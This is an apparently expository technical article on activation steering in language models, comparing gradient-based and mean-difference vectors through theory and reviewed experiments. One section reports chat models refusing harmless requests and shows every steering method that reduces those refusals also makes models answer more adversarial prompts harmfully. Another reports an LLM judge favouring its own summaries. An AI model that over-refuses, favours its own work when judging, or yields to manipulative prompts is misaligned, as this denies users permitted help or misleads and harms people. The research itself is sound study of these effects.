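Adding a small vector $v$ to an activation changes an output score by about $g\cdot v$, where $g$ is the gradient of that score. The same rule predicts side effects. Suppose a second score measures something the user wants to preserve, such as the tone of the reply, and has gradient $c$. Steering changes it by about $c\cdot v$, so the side effect per unit of wanted change is

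$$\frac{c\cdot v}{g\cdot v}.$$

The steering strength cancels out of this ratio, which therefore compares directions as if each had moved the target by the same amount.

The shortest vector that raises the target score by 1 is $g/\lVert g\rVert^2$, which points along the score's gradient $g$ and has length $1/\lVert g\rVert$. Its side effect on another score with gradient $c$ is $c\cdot g/\lVert g\rVert^2$, which is zero only if the two gradients are perpendicular. The shortest vector therefore doesn't always have the smallest side effects.

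### A worked example

Suppose an activation has only three numbers. The first represents the concept the user wants to change, such as willingness to accept correction. The second represents a correlated trait, an agreeable tone. No later layer uses the third. Every vector in the table below is scaled to raise the target score by exactly 1. The mean difference is $(1,2,2)$ in the first two settings and $(2,1,2)$ in the last.

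| Gradient of the target score | Steering vector | Vector after scaling | Change in trait | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0, 0)$ | Mean difference | $(1, 2, 2)$ | 2 | 3 |
| | Gradient | $(1, 0, 0)$ | 0 | 1 |
| $(1, 0.5, 0)$ | Mean difference | $(0.5, 1, 1)$ | 1 | 1.5 |
| | Gradient | $(0.8, 0.4, 0)$ | 0.4 | 0.89 |
| | Gradient, trait projected out | $(1, 0, 0)$ | 0 | 1 |
| $(0.1, 1, 0)$ | Mean difference | $(1.67, 0.83, 1.67)$ | 0.83 | 2.5 |
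| | Gradient | $(0.10, 0.99, 0)$ | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| | Gradient, trait projected out | $(10, 0, 0)$ | 0 | 10 |

When the gradient is $(1,0,0)$, tone doesn't affect the score that the later layers compute. Unlike the gradient, the mean difference still makes the model more agreeable. The third number in the mean difference is harmless, but it makes the vector longer. If a researcher scaled both vectors to length 1, the mean difference would raise the score by only a third as much as the gradient.

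With $(1,0.5,0)$, an agreeable tone also raises the score a little. The gradient then includes some tone, because changing both numbers is the shortest way to raise the score. Projecting out the tone removes this side effect, and the vector needs to be only about 12% longer to raise the score by the same amount.

With $(0.1,1,0)$, the score depends almost entirely on tone. This could happen if the model chose between answers A and B by how friendly they sounded. The gradient vector raises the score almost entirely by making the tone more agreeable, and hardly changes the concept. The mean difference changes the tone by a similar amount but changes the concept twice as much, so it is better for a user who wants to change the concept. Projecting the trait out of the gradient doesn't solve this, because the remaining vector has to be ten times as long to raise the score by the same amount.

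The contributions of the three numbers add up, so part of a vector can raise a score more than the whole vector does if the rest lowers the score. Whether a vector contains a trait is separate from whether the score depends on that trait. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for training, between the concepts a model expresses and those it relies on. For example, a model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it. A gradient depends only on what the score relies on, so it points the wrong way if the score relies on the wrong thing.

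### The least costly direction

Projecting out a trait treats any change to it as unacceptable and every other change as free. A more flexible approach gives each change a price. Let the total cost of adding $v$ be $v^\top M v$, where $M$ is a symmetric matrix and every non-zero vector has a positive cost. The diagonal entries of $M$ set the price of changing each number, and the other entries set the price of changing two numbers together. The least costly vector that raises the target score by 1 solves

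$$\min_v\; v^\top M v \quad\text{subject to}\quad g\cdot v = 1.$$

At the minimum, the derivative of the cost must point along the derivative of the constraint, so $Mv$ is a multiple of $g$. Solving for $v$ and scaling it to meet the constraint gives

$$v = \frac{M^{-1}g}{g^\top M^{-1}g}.$$

With the same gradient $(1, 0.5, 0)$, suppose a change in tone carries four times the penalty of an equal change in either of the other numbers. The vector with the smallest total penalty is then about $(0.94, 0.12, 0)$, which moves the tone by 0.12 instead of 0.4. If the penalty on tone is 100 times the others, the tone changes by only 0.005. As that penalty grows without limit, the vector approaches the one with tone projected out.

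If $M$ is the identity matrix, the formula returns the gradient itself. So the plain gradient is the least harmful choice only if all changes of equal length do equal harm. There is little reason to expect this in a language model, where some directions in an activation affect many outputs and others affect almost none.

A retain penalty supplies a better matrix. For small vectors, the KL divergence between the original and the steered output is approximately

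$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,p_v) \approx \tfrac12\, v^\top F v,$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to each change in the activation. Averaging $F$ over the retain prompts gives the price of disturbing them. Training a vector to maximise $g\cdot v$ minus $\lambda$ times this divergence leads to $v = F^{-1}g/\lambda$, provided that $F$ has an inverse. In this approximation, the weight $\lambda$ changes only the length of the vector, and the choice of retain prompts determines its direction.

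### Why the mean difference follows the data

The mean difference can also be a least-cost direction, for a cost that comes from the data. To see this, suppose that the activations follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $m$ and covariance matrix $S$, whose entries record how strongly the numbers in the activation vary together. Suppose too that an example's label depends on its activation only through $t = g\cdot h$, perhaps with some random error. For Gaussian variables, the average activation among examples with a given value of $t$ is

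$$\mathbb{E}[h\mid t] = m + \frac{Sg}{g^\top S g}\,\big(t-\mathbb{E}[t]\big).$$

Averaging this over the positive examples and subtracting its average over the negative ones gives the mean difference:

$$d = Sg\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[t\mid +]-\mathbb{E}[t\mid -]}{g^\top S g}.$$

The fraction is a single number, so $d$ points along $Sg$.

The mean difference $(1,2,2)$ in the worked example could arise in this way. Let the concept have a variance of 1, and let the trait and the unused number each equal twice the concept plus independent noise with a variance of 1. Then

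$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&2\\2&5&4\\2&4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad S\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The score depends only on the concept, but the mean difference also includes everything that usually rises with it.

The mean difference $Sg$ has the form $M^{-1}g$ with $M = S^{-1}$, so it minimises $v^\top S^{-1}v$. This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a step relative to how much the data normally vary in that direction. The gradient vector $(1,0,0)$ has an ordinary length of 1 and a Mahalanobis length of 3, while the mean difference $(1,2,2)$ has an ordinary length of 3 and a Mahalanobis length of 1. Raising the concept while holding tone fixed is a small change to the activation, but it creates a combination that is rare in the data.

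This is a serious argument for the mean difference. The later layers learned to process the combinations that occur in ordinary text, so they may respond to an unusual combination in ways that the gradient, measured at the original activation, doesn't predict. How often this happens in real models is an empirical question, but it probably depends on how far the vector moves the activation.

The relation also requires the labels and the model's score to depend on the same combination $g\cdot h$. In the example where the score depended almost entirely on tone, the researcher's labels described willingness to accept correction, so the mean difference needn't point along $Sg$, where $g$ is the gradient of that score.

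### Patterns and filters

Neuroscientists had already drawn this distinction when using classifiers to interpret brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) use "filter" for the weights that extract a signal and "pattern" for the way the signal appears in the measurements. They prove that the pattern for a single signal is proportional to $Sw$, where $w$ is the filter. The gradient and the mean difference are related in the same way.

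In their simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal, so the best filter is $(1,-1)$. But the signal appears only in the first channel, so its pattern is $(1,0)$. A surgeon who took the filter's large weight on the second channel as evidence of brain activity there might operate in the wrong place.

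Steering with the gradient has a side effect in the same example. Suppose that later layers compute the signal by subtracting the second channel from the first. The gradient is then $(1,-1)$, and the shortest step that raises the signal by 1 is $(0.5,-0.5)$. This step also lowers the heartbeat reading by 0.5, so any other part of the model that uses the heartbeat will receive a wrong value. Adding the pattern $(1,0)$ also raises the signal by 1 but doesn't change the heartbeat reading. So steering with a gradient can change a trait that steering with the mean difference does not, even when the score measures exactly what the user wants.

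Haufe and colleagues also simulate two classes whose averages differ by $(3,0)$. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to $(1,2)$, so it gives twice as much weight to the second channel, whose average is the same in both classes. Including that channel raises the correlation with the class label from 0.83 to 0.92, because it helps cancel noise in the first channel.

A linear probe trained on activations is a filter in this sense. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance $S$, the best probe has weights proportional to $S^{-1}d$. These weights point in the same direction as the mean difference $d$ only in special cases, such as when the entries of the activation are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Adding a probe's weights to an activation therefore carries the same risk of producing unusual combinations as adding a gradient.

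### The best choice when the readout is unknown

A second argument for the mean difference concerns its effect on the model. Nora Belrose proved in a 2023 post for EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, that the mean difference is the best direction in the worst case when a researcher knows which examples show a concept but not how the later layers use it.

The proof assumes that the model computes the concept as a linear function $\eta(h)=\beta\cdot h+a$ with unknown weights $\beta$. Its only other assumption is that $\eta$ predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant would. The labels may be noisy or describe a concept that only partly matches the one the model uses.

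The first step shows that $\beta\cdot d$ is positive. If it weren't, the average of $\eta$ over the positive examples would be no higher than over the negative ones. The prediction loss is convex, as nearly all standard classification losses are, so replacing each prediction with the average for its class can't increase the expected loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average can't increase it either, because this never lowers the predictions for positive examples or raises those for negative ones. A constant would then predict the labels at least as well as $\eta$, which contradicts the assumption.

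The second step splits the unknown weights into a part along $d$ and a part perpendicular to it:

$$\beta = b\,d+\beta_\perp,\qquad b>0.$$

For a steering direction $u$ of length 1, the change in the readout is

$$u\cdot\beta = b\,(u\cdot d)+u\cdot\beta_\perp.$$

The assumptions put no limit on the direction of $\beta_\perp$, so if $u$ has any component perpendicular to $d$, some possible readout will respond to that component negatively, and strongly enough to outweigh the first term. If $u$ points along $d$, the second term vanishes and the effect is positive for every possible readout.

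For example, suppose the mean difference is $(1,2,2)$ and a researcher guesses that the model's output depends only on the first coordinate. If the actual readout vector is $\beta=(-1,1,0)$, adding $(1,0,0)$ lowers the output by 1, while adding the mean difference raises it by 1.

The theorem guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size, because $b$ can be arbitrarily small. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, restate the proof to justify using mean differences. They steered six models that process images and text, using vectors from 100 image pairs. At the best layer, the vectors made the models express a target emotion 75% of the time on average, but an abstract concept such as justice only 25% of the time. The models may also represent abstract concepts in ways that no single linear readout captures,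 in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

Belrose's post calls the optimal edit trivial when $\beta$ is known, because moving along $\beta$ gives the largest effect per unit length. Backpropagation supplies $\beta$ for any score that a researcher can write down, at least near the current activation. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer the mean difference over the gradient of a trustworthy score. It matters when the score is a poor stand-in for the concept, as in the example where the score depended mostly on tone, because the readout that the user cares about is still unknown even though the score's gradient is known exactly.

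Belrose's optimality result concerns the effect on one readout, and Im and Li's earlier one concerns how closely the shifted activations match the positive examples. Neither accounts for side effects, so a direction can be optimal in both senses and still change the tone of every reply.

It follows from the first step of the proof that no linear classifier can do better than a constant once the mean difference is projected out, because the two classes then have the same average activation. Projecting out the gradient doesn't make the averages equal. With a mean difference of $(1,2,2)$ and a gradient of $(1,0,0)$, they still differ by $(0,2,2)$ afterwards, so a probe can detect the concept even though the score no longer changes with it. Projecting out the mean difference is therefore necessary for hiding information, but may not be for changing a decision.

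### Dual steering

The least-cost formula needs a matrix $M$ that reflects how the model uses its activations. At the last layer, an exact answer is available, and *The Information Geometry of Softmax* uses it for a method called dual steering. The final activation $\lambda$ determines the probability of each token $y$ through that token's output vector $\gamma_y$:

$$P(y\mid\lambda)=\exp\big(\lambda\cdot\gamma_y-A(\lambda)\big).$$

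The term $A(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Its derivative is the average output vector under the current probabilities, $\phi(\lambda)=\sum_y P(y\mid\lambda)\,\gamma_y$.

Ordinary steering with a linear probe $\beta$ moves the activation from $\lambda$ to $\lambda+t\beta$. Dual steering moves the average output vector instead, and looks for the activation $\lambda'$ that satisfies

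$$\phi(\lambda')=\phi(\lambda)+t\beta.$$

To prove that this disturbs the output least, we minimise the KL divergence from the original output to the steered one over all activations $\lambda'$ with the same probe score. Apart from a constant, that divergence equals $A(\lambda')-\phi(\lambda)\cdot\lambda'$, and its derivative is $\phi(\lambda')-\phi(\lambda)$. At the minimum, the derivative has no component along any direction that leaves the probe score unchanged, so it must be a multiple of $\beta$.

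This minimises the total change in output, including the change the user wanted. A further assumption turns it into a result about side effects. Suppose that the model continues "He is my" with "father" 60% of the time, "mother" 20% and "friend" 20%. An ideal shift from male to female might give "father" 20% and "mother" 60%, and leave "friend" at 20%. The off-target distribution combines "father" and "mother" into a single "parent" category, which has a probability of 80% before and after. If the distribution over all such pairs separates into a gender part and an off-target part, the KL divergence splits into two terms:

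$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=(\text{probability of the pairs})\times D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\text{gender}}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\text{off-target}}.$$

The probability of the pairs here is the probability before steering. If the probe score fully determines the gender part, the first term is the same for every candidate $\lambda'$, so minimising the total minimises the off-target divergence.

For a small step $\Delta$, dual steering solves

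$$\mathrm{Cov}[\gamma\mid\lambda]\,\Delta=\varepsilon\beta,$$

where the covariance describes how the output vectors vary under the current token probabilities. This is the least-cost formula, with the covariance as $M$ and the probe's weights as $g$. The covariance is also the Fisher information matrix for this layer.

The equation often has no solution in practice. For example, if the model puts nearly all its probability on "father" and "uncle", the covariance contains no variation between "father" and "mother". The researchers therefore add a small multiple of the identity matrix, then recompute the covariance and take another step. With a very large multiple, the method would become ordinary steering. Computing the covariance for all 262,000 tokens would also be too slow, so they use the 20,000 most likely ones.

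They tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B by changing verb forms and switching from English to French, and on MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images with text, by changing colours and objects. Dual and ordinary steering both raised the probability of the target concept to almost 1, but dual steering generally kept the off-target KL divergence lower along the way than ordinary steering along the same direction. When Gemma was steered from "maintain" towards "maintains", ordinary steering moved a lot of probability to unrelated words such as "to", while dual steering moved it almost directly from one verb form to the other.

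These tests measure whether correcting a direction with $M^{-1}$ reduces side effects. They don't compare gradients with mean differences, because both methods used mean differences as their probes. Ordinary steering that added the mean difference between final activations directly often kept off-target divergence low too, although it could still change the ranking of unrelated tokens.

The least-cost formula may explain this. A small difference $\delta$ between activations corresponds to a difference of about $\mathrm{Cov}[\gamma\mid\lambda]\,\delta$ between average output vectors. Dual steering along this output difference multiplies it by the inverse covariance, which gives back $\delta$. If the covariance were the same in every context, adding the ordinary mean difference would be a form of dual steering, but the covariance varies with the token probabilities, so the match is only approximate.

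The assumption about the probe didn't hold exactly either. Dual-steered activations usually gave the target concept a lower probability than natural activations with the same probe score. The experiments also covered only the final layer, while most steering takes place in the middle of the model. There, the matrix would have to include the response of every layer between the steered layer and the output.

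### Many vectors with the same effect

A single score places only one condition on a steering vector. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, 4,095 independent directions are perpendicular to the gradient. Adding any of them to the steering vector leaves the score unchanged to first order, but may change other properties substantially. A test of the target behaviour therefore can't identify the vector with the fewest side effects.

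This freedom also makes it possible to reduce side effects. If the properties to protect have gradients $c_1,\dots,c_k$ and $g$ isn't a combination of them, there is a vector that raises the target and leaves those properties unchanged. The vector has to be longer the closer $g$ is to such a combination. In the worked example, its length reached 10 when the score depended mostly on the trait to be protected.

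Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extend the argument from one score to all the logits. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, a matrix whose rows are the gradients of the individual token logits. If $Jv_0=0$, then

$$J(v+v_0)=Jv,$$

so $v$ and $v+v_0$ have the same effect to first order. Whenever such a $v_0$ exists, infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent, and their outputs can't reveal which one represents the concept.

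Vectors that are equivalent in this strict sense have the same side effects on the logits, so the choice between them hardly matters to a user. But the condition is hard to meet. A vocabulary usually has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so there may be no nonzero direction that the Jacobian maps to zero. The Jacobian also differs between prompts, and $v_0$ would have to satisfy the condition on all of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the number of unused directions from how activations vary over 200 prompts, but acknowledge that they haven't verified that moving along these directions leaves the output unchanged.

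Their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct support a weaker claim that is more relevant to side effects. They steered five traits, including formality and sentiment, with mean-difference vectors, and found that adding random perpendicular vectors of length 1 barely changed how classifiers scored the generated text. The average effect was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and the researchers treat anything below 0.2 as negligible.

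The logits changed much more. In a separate test, adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector changed the logits by 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector had. For truthfulness in Qwen, steering moved the logits by a distance of 113, and the perpendicular vector moved them by another 118. Some of this distance may come from raising or lowering all logits together, which doesn't affect the probabilities. Still, similar trait scores are not evidence that two vectors have similar effects on everything else.

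Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared each mean difference with the direction along which the activations varied most. The two gave similar trait scores even for sentiment in Llama, where they were partly opposed (cosine similarity −0.54). The theory allows this, but the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect on the trait.

### Where first-order reasoning fails

All these predictions start from a gradient at one activation, but a steering vector has to work on many prompts. Suppose two prompts have gradients $(1,2)$ and $(1,-4)$. Their average is $(1,-1)$, and adding it raises the score by 5 on the second prompt but lowers it by 1 on the first. Normalising both gradients before averaging gives about $(0.35,-0.04)$, which raises both scores.

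Mean differences have the same problem. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) attributes their unreliability mainly to training pairs whose activation differences point in different directions, and less to variation in the size of those differences. Steering also worked better when the positive and negative activations were clearly separated along the mean difference.

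A gradient can also miss a direction that raises the score only after a larger step. Let the score be $0.1h_1+\max(0,h_2-1)$ and start at $h=(0,0)$. The gradient there is $(0.1,0)$, because a small change in $h_2$ does nothing. A step of length 3 along the gradient raises the score by 0.3, while a step of the same length along $h_2$ raises it by 2. If the positive examples have high values of $h_2$, the mean difference will include the $h_2$ direction that the local gradient misses. Training a vector over several steps and many prompts can help, because some of the activations will already be in the region where $h_2$ affects the score.

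Side effects also change with the steering strength $\alpha$. The first-order rule predicts that a score such as tone changes in proportion to $\alpha$. For general damage, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves that the cross-entropy of a simplified, perfectly trained model on its training data rises in proportion to $\alpha^2$ when $\alpha$ is small. There is no term proportional to $\alpha$ because the trained model is already at the minimum of its loss. The researchers found the same U-shaped curve of cross-entropy around $\alpha = 0$ in real language models, using a million tokens of web text.

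Halving a small steering strength should halve the intended change but cut the general damage to a quarter. This favours directions that reach the target at low strength. For the same reason, a comparison of two methods can reverse if one is run at a higher strength than it needs.

At moderate strengths, even the sign of an effect can change. In the simplified model, most tokens become more likely as $\alpha$ grows, then peak and become less likely. Tokens unrelated to the target peak earlier than tokens that express it. The researchers saw similar rises and falls in real models. A side effect that is growing at one strength may have almost disappeared at a higher one, so one can infer little about the rest of the range from measurements at a single strength.

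At very large strengths, the original activation stops mattering. Transformers rescale the residual stream before they compute the logits, so as $\alpha$ grows, the added vector eventually overwhelms everything else. The logits then approach

$$\mathrm{LN}(v)\,W^\top,$$

where $\mathrm{LN}$ is the final normalisation and $W$ contains the output vectors of the tokens. The prompt doesn't appear in this expression. At a strength of 200, a vector for joy made words such as "happiness" and "ecstatic" some of the likeliest next tokens. The limit holds for any steering vector, however the researcher obtained it, so a gradient direction that is very precise for small steps will also make the model ignore its prompt if the strength is high enough.

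## Experiments that compare the two kinds of direction on one task

In theory, either kind of direction can cause side effects, but experiments are needed to measure how often this happens in trained models. Several research groups have built both kinds of vector for the same behaviour in the same model and measured what else changed. Their results disagree, partly because the methods differ in more than how they compute the vector. An optimised vector may be trained on different examples from those used for the mean-difference vector, applied at a less suitable strength, or trained with a retain penalty in its loss. Any of these differences could make the results better or worse in a way that is mistaken for an effect of using the gradient.

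### Reducing needless refusals

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, but they also refuse some harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, used steering to reduce these needless refusals and checked whether anything else changed. They call this property specificity and distinguish three kinds:

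- General specificity means that unrelated abilities survive. They measure it with MMLU, GSM8K and perplexity.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour survives. Here, the model should still refuse requests that really are harmful.
- Robust specificity means that the related behaviour also survives in unusual conditions, including prompts written to manipulate the model.

One study compared five methods on four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The mean difference is the difference between average activations on answered requests and on needless refusals, and a linear probe learns to separate the same two sets. The optimised vector minimises the cross-entropy of the desired responses. Rank-one finetuning trains a single vector on both the probe's task and the cross-entropy loss. Partial orthogonalisation takes a mean difference for needless refusals and removes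 part of its overlap with a mean difference for justified refusals.

Each method learned from 256 examples. In one version of the experiment, the examples covered only harmless requests. In the other, the desired examples also included harmful requests that the model refused, to protect that behaviour. Partial orthogonalisation always uses such control examples. The table shows changes in percentage points, averaged over the four models.

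| Method | Control examples | Harmless requests answered | Same, harder test set | MMLU | Safety on harmful requests | Safety under adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | No | +17 | +24 | −3 | −2 | −18 |
| Linear probe | No | +16 | +22 | −3 | −2 | −18 |
| Optimised vector | No | +16 | +30 | −4 | −4 | −23 |
| Rank-one finetuning | No | +16 | +22 | −1 | −1 | −17 |
| Mean difference | Yes | +17 | +25 | −2 | −3 | −19 |
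| Linear probe | Yes | +15 | +28 | −2 | −4 | −16 |
| Optimised vector | Yes | +10 | −1 | −11 | +2 | −12 |
| Rank-one finetuning | Yes | +15 | +21 | −1 | −2 | −17 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | Yes | +13 | +35 | 0 | +2 | −14 |

Without control examples, the optimised vector did better than the mean difference on the harder test set but slightly worse on every measure of side effects. Most of its advantage came from Llama-3.1-8B, where it gained 32 points and the mean difference gained 14. On the other three models, the two methods were within two points of each other.

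Adding control examples hardly affected the mean difference but made the optimised vector much less useful. The vector no longer helped on the harder test set, and on Llama-3.1-8B it reduced the share of these harmless requests that the model answered by 21 percentage points compared with no steering. It did preserve refusals of harmful requests, though. The training algorithm and loss were unchanged, so the examples must account for the difference. A few extra examples move an average only a little, but they required the optimised vector to make refusals more likely on some prompts and answers more likely on others.

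The two methods also used different data. The mean difference uses the needless refusals as negative examples, but the cross-entropy loss uses only desired responses. A loss that also suppresses the unwanted response, such as Dunefsky and Cohan's mixed objective, would have made the data more similar.

The optimised vector's worst result was on Qwen-2.5-7B with control examples, where MMLU accuracy fell from 62% to 33% and perplexity rose from about 4 to 16. This was the only statistically significant loss of general ability for any method in the refusal experiment. The vector's strength may be part of the cause. Training adds the vector at strength 1, but Goyal and Daumé report using it at strength 3 on Qwen and 0.5 on both Llama models. They chose each strength by how well it separated harmless from harmful requests on validation data, without considering fluency. The experiment therefore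 doesn't match the methods on vector length, target effect or side effects.

Excessive strength can't fully explain the optimised vector's poor results, because the vector also did badly at strength 1 in a second experiment. That experiment steered models to answer from a supplied passage even when it contradicted what they had learned in training. For example, a passage might state that Duke won the 1994 college basketball championship, which Arkansas actually won. The mean difference raised the share of answers that followed the passage by an average of 17 points, and the optimised vector by 15. But the optimised vector lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 10 points, compared with 1 for the mean difference. The largest loss was 27 points, on Llama-3.1-8B at strength 1.

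Partial orthogonalisation had the best result on the harder refusal test, with no average loss on MMLU or in safety on ordinary harmful requests. It removes the overlap with justified refusals from its vector without using a gradient of the model's output, so protecting a known property doesn't always require optimisation. The earlier worked example projects the agreeable tone out of a steering vector in a similar way. Partial orthogonalisation also projects its vector out of the activations, whereas the other methods add theirs, which may explain part of the result.

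None of the methods achieved robust specificity. In all four models, every method made harmful answers to adversarial prompts more common, with or without control examples. Methods that removed more needless refusals generally lost more robustness, so the optimised vector's smaller loss with control examples is partly due to its removing few needless refusals. Goyal and Daumé found that adversarial prompts produce activations close to those of harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests is therefore likely to make it more willing to answer adversarial prompts too. Ordinary harmful requests don't reveal this problem, in either the training data or the test.

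The passage experiment had a similar weakness. When the researchers supplied a passage about the wrong year, accuracy fell by 18 points with the mean difference and 17 with the optimised vector. The steered models relied more on any passage, including irrelevant ones.

Other work ranks the methods differently. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) averages eleven measures of side effects on two Gemma models and finds that methods without optimisation generally have worse trade-offs, though no steering method dominates ordinary prompting. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, the optimised direction lowered TruthfulQA accuracy less than the mean difference did in all seven models, but its training also included a retain penalty, which may explain the smaller drop.

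### Correcting a biased judge

Developers often use language models to grade text, but these models tend to prefer their own writing. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this bias while preserving the model's legitimate judgements. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compare its own summaries of news articles with summaries by GPT-3.5. A panel of three other models then voted on which summary was better.

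A vote for Llama's own summary counted as biased if the panel preferred GPT-3.5's, and as legitimate if the panel agreed with Llama. In a third group of cases, Llama and the panel both preferred GPT-3.5's summary. A perfect vector would reverse every biased vote and leave the others unchanged.

The mean difference was the average activation on unbiased votes minus the average on biased ones. Barzdukas and colleagues trained the optimised vector with Dunefsky and Cohan's mixed objective to make the panel's choice more likely and Llama's biased choice less likely. They trained it for 20 steps on the fifth of biased cases in which Llama most strongly favoured its own summary. They tested each method with prompts that named each summary's author and with prompts that didn't.

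| Method | Authors named | Biased votes corrected | Legitimate votes for own summary overturned | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Yes | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised vector | Yes | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Mean difference | No | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector | No | 97% | 47% | 50% |

A vector that made Llama always vote against its own summaries would score 100%, 100% and 0%. The mean difference came close to these scores with both kinds of prompt, removing nearly all the votes for Llama's own summaries, whether or not they were deserved.

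When the authors were hidden, the optimised vector corrected as many biased votes as the mean difference did. It overturned far fewer correct votes for Llama's own summaries, but more than twice as many correct votes for GPT-3.5's. If the two groups of correct votes were equally large, it would have overturned about 49% of them overall, compared with 55% for the mean difference. When the authors were named, the optimised vector corrected fewer than a quarter of the biased votes and still overturned most of the correct ones.

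The small advantage with hidden authors may come from the data. The researchers trained the optimised vector on two possible votes on the same pair of summaries. The mean difference compared biased votes on some articles with unbiased votes on others, so it also included whatever else distinguished the two groups of articles. A mean difference between the two possible votes on each prompt would have been a closer comparison. The researchers also applied both vectors with a multiplier of 0.1, but this doesn't make the vectors equally long. They didn't use a retain penalty.

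Finetuning Llama's weights on all three groups of votes did much less damage. It corrected 49% of biased votes while overturning 11% of legitimate votes for Llama's own summaries and 8% of correct votes for GPT-3.5. Finetuning can make more complicated changes than a single vector can, but it also used examples of votes that should stay the same, and the vector was optimised without them.

All these percentages call for caution. When people checked the panel's decisions, they agreed with 85% in the legitimate group, 91% in the group where Llama and the panel both chose GPT-3.5, and only 44% in the biased group. There were only two summaries to choose from, so people may have sided with Llama in more than half of the cases that the vectors were supposed to correct. A baseline prompt that warned Llama about its bias reportedly corrected no biased votes but overturned every legitimate vote for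 its own summary. This is hard to explain, and that row of results may list the votes that stayed the same rather than the votes that changed.

### Spillover between human values

Steering one value may also change others. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged human values on a circle, with compatible values such as achievement and power close together and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity on opposite sides. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) used a 20-value version of the circle to test whether steering one value changes the others as the theory predicts.

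For each value, they sampled 200 questions with one answer that expressed the value and another that didn't. They built vectors from these pairs with seven methods and tested how often the steered model chose the answer that expressed the value. The three gradient-based methods were Dunefsky and Cohan's mixed objective, BiPO and COLD-Steer, which estimates how one gradient update to the model's weights would shift its activations. The table compares them with the mean difference on the base versions of two models. Its last two columns show the rank correlation between how similar any two of the 20 vectors are and how close their values are on Schwartz's circle.

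| Method | Gain on target, Qwen3.5-9B | Gain on target, Llama-3.1-8B | Match with circle, Qwen | Match with circle, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 11.7 points | 17.6 points | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Mixed objective | 9.6 | 6.0 | 0.11 | −0.05 |
| BiPO | 8.9 | 6.3 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| COLD-Steer | 5.5 | 7.5 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Average activations, no steering | – | – | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The spillover followed the same pattern. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each value in turn and measured the change in accuracy on the other 19. They scored how consistently this change declined with distance around the circle, from −1 to 1. On Qwen, the gradient-based methods scored between 0.08 and 0.20, while the mean difference and three related methods scored between 0.33 and 0.83. On Llama, the gradient-based methods scored below zero, meaning they tended to help conflicting values more than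 compatible ones. The other four methods scored between 0.43 and 0.99.

This fits the earlier result that a mean difference includes whatever usually accompanies its target. If arguments for achievement often appeal to power as well, the achievement vector will contain some of the power direction. The dataset made this more likely, because annotators could assign several values to one argument. When the researchers rebuilt it so that about half of the arguments had only one value, the mean difference's match with the circle fell from 0.46 to 0.32 on Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.43 on Llama. The match for the gradient-based methods stayed close to zero.

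The researchers also ruled out writing style as the explanation for the gap between the two groups of methods. Most value-aligned answers came from human-written arguments, while a language model had written the contrasting answers, so the mean difference might have captured style. The gap remained after a model paraphrased all the questions and answers.

Orderly spillover is easier to predict, but it is still a side effect if a user wants to increase a model's emphasis on achievement alone and its emphasis on power also rises. A method can score close to zero because it hardly affects other values or because it affects them in no particular order. The score also excludes uniform damage, because Abootorabi and colleagues first subtract each vector's average effect on other values. A vector that lowered accuracy on all 19 by ten points would appear to have no effect. The results therefore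 don't show which method has the smallest side effects overall.

All the methods in this study used the same kind of answer pairs and none used a retain penalty, so extra data and such a penalty can't explain the differences in the results. The choice of layer might explain them. The researchers chose the layer where activations for the two kinds of answer were easiest to separate. This is a natural criterion for a mean difference, but a trained vector may be best able to change the output at a different layer.

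Steering strength may also explain the result, especially on Llama, where the mean difference gained more than twice as much on the target as any gradient-based method. Weak steering changes other values only slightly, and noise can easily hide the order of those changes. With a tenth of the 200 pairs held out for testing, each value has only about 20 test questions, so one changed answer moves its accuracy by about five points. Across all methods and both models, one measure of orderly spillover correlated almost as strongly with the gain on the target (0.78) as with the match with the circle (0.84). Comparing the methods at equal target gains would show how much of the difference between them remains.

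The split between the groups depends on what the gradient is taken of. ODESteer, which is grouped with the mean difference, also follows a gradient, but of a classifier trained on activations. Its vectors matched the circle with correlations of 0.27 on Qwen and 0.31 on Llama, higher than those of all three methods that used the model's output.

### A predictor's gradients in image generation

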